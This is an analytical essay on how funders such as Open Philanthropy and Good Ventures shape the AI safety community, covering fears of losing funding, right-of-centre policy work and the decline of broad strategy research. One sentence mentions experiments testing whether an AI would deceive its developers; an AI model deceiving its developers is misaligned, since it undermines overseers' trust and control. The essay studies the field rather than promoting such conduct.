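Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (concern for the very long-run future) and existential risk have merged into a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this happens in online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student whose beliefs, career and reading are all shaped by this community. She reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

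Money helps at every stage, since donors pay for groups, career advisers, researchers and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues point to the FTX Future Fund, whose grants in 2022 strengthened the community and spread its ideas. But they say the community was still strong after the fund collapsed, which suggests that it didn't depend on that one donor. Their account describes how the community works and doesn't compare people who got money with people who didn't, so it doesn't show how many members would have been convinced by the arguments without the money.

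Burrell and Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which that paper appeared, complain more broadly that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science journals, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* instead warns that AI safety researchers, by building their own institutions outside universities, may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems.

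The most direct evidence that researchers fear losing funding comes from two people in the field, who published a critique in 2021 of how their colleagues study existential risk. They said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They also said senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised leading figures in effective altruism could lose funding, including from Open Philanthropy. The two didn't know whether this fear was justified.

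One reader objected that people often go from saying that concerns about funders' influence could be real to saying that they are. That's a fair objection to the claim that funders punish critics. But a false belief that they do could keep people just as quiet, and no one can count the papers that people decided not to write because of it.

Open Philanthropy's best reply is that it has paid for disagreement. Its 2023 contest rewarded several essays arguing that AI was less dangerous than people feared, and Schukraft wrote that the organisation remained interested in challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. It also funded Robin Hanson, who disagreed with its staff about how fast an AI could improve. These examples partly support the reply, but a prize pays for one essay and doesn't show whether a critic could get a salary for five years.

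In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team answered some of the other complaints. He said the organisation had no single view on AI, and that its staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had suggested that effective altruists were describing the danger mildly because of what they could say in polite company. The staff member replied that he mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky about how confident anyone can be, and he encouraged people who think superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly and often.

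A colleague of his also collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies in public. Two of the people listed turned out not to be grantees, but the other examples suggest that the funder tolerates criticism of AI companies. They are weaker evidence that it tolerates criticism of itself.

Donors can influence policy as well as research. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, supports the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in government. Journalists have asked whether this gives the couple too much say over AI policy. The staff member pointed out that the fellows regularly work with Republicans, so they don't serve only one party. He also thought that most concrete progress on AI risk had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, which is unlikely to reassure critics of donor influence.

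The same question now arises about AI companies. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what will happen if an AI company's staff become the main donors to the groups that are supposed to oversee it. Even without threats from donors, a watchdog whose supporters own a lot of Anthropic stock might find it easier to publish criticism of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

### When Good Ventures pulled out

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that it had funded on Open Philanthropy's advice. This was a useful test of how much one donor's preferences matter, because Good Ventures would no longer fund some work that Open Philanthropy's staff supported. Staff could still recommend those grants, but they had to find another funder.

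The clearest public account concerns right-of-centre AI policy. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. The staff member who gave this account said that the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He thought millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for it, but that good projects were scarce. He said his team had found only a few despite years of searching.

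A critic disagreed. He thought Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, that other donors turned down most of the grants it referred to them, and that this discouraged people from working with the political right. He knew of one or two right-of-centre projects that had found money, but had the impression that Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. He also thought its staff didn't meet most of the people who could do such work well.

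The staff member denied the 95% figure, particularly for his own team. It was certainly too high by the following year, when about a fifth of the money came from other donors. (The critic might have excluded some of that, since he only wanted to count money that the donors wouldn't have given anyway.)

Both sides could be partly right about the shortage of projects. People don't start an organisation if they expect nobody to fund it, so a donor's reluctance can produce the lack of good applicants that staff later observe. But there may also have been few conservatives who cared about catastrophic risks from AI, whatever Good Ventures did. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to find the people who considered starting a group and didn't.

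Another commenter suggested that the largest funder say clearly which areas it won't pay for. Someone who cares about one of those areas might then keep a well-paid job and fund the work himself instead of quitting to do it.

Other donors were available to fund right-of-centre AI policy work, so the withdrawal probably changed who paid for it more than whether it happened. Work in an area with no second rich backer would have been much harder to sustain.

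### Did funders kill off broad strategy research?

Strategy work, counted together with forecasting and the mathematics of ideal agents, fell from 67% of the history dataset's events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, mainly because other kinds of work grew.

Some of the change also comes from how the compiler gathered the data. The events up to 2012 are all foundings of organisations, several of them institutes for studying humanity's future, while later events include papers, laws and summits. For 2024 and 2025, the compiler took research milestones largely from a review of technical AI safety, which would leave out most strategy papers. He also recorded recent years in far more detail than early ones. A third of the events since 2024 count as governance, though some of that work covers the same questions about power and rivalry that strategy researchers used to ask.

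Even if the 6% is too low, the balance of the field did change, and funders may have contributed. Campos and Schiff describe a shift in 2015 and 2016 away from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and towards people who expected AI to improve gradually. If progress is gradual, experiments look like a better investment than theory. Holden Karnofsky, who held this view, ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme from 2016. ChatGPT came out six years later, so large language models can't have been the original reason for his preference.

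Researchers have a much better reason to run experiments now than in 2014, when nobody could test whether a powerful general-purpose AI would deceive its developers. A graduate student can now run a version of that experiment on a real model in an afternoon. The growth of research on human preferences suggests that many people would have moved to experiments even if funders had been neutral.

The Future of Humanity Institute, the best-known home for broad strategy research, closed in April 2024. Funders don't seem to have caused the closure. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds in 2020, so donors couldn't have saved it just by offering more money.

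The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. This reduced research on ideal agents, which the compiler groups with strategy research. The institute hadn't solved the problem it was studying, nor had it run out of donors, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed it the next year. It now argues about who should build advanced AI and when, which is still a question about strategy, though it no longer mainly does research.

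AI companies drew people away as well. Campos and Schiff note that companies could pay extremely high wages and offer access to the best models, which nonprofits couldn't match. A strategy researcher who joins a company may keep studying the same questions, but her employer can keep the results private. Some people move from companies to nonprofits, as Daniel Kokotajlo did before co-writing *AI 2027*.

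The case against funders is therefore fairly weak. They probably sped up a move to experiments that would have happened anyway, and they kept paying for some strategy research. It's more plausible that they influenced which kind of strategy research survived. A funder that wants useful results within months will get more short papers on current policy and fewer books like *The Age of Em*.

Funders already have the records to test whether money decides what gets studied. Like Myers, they could compare applicants with equally good proposals who won or lost funding because of how much money was available, and see which of them were still studying AI futures five years later.
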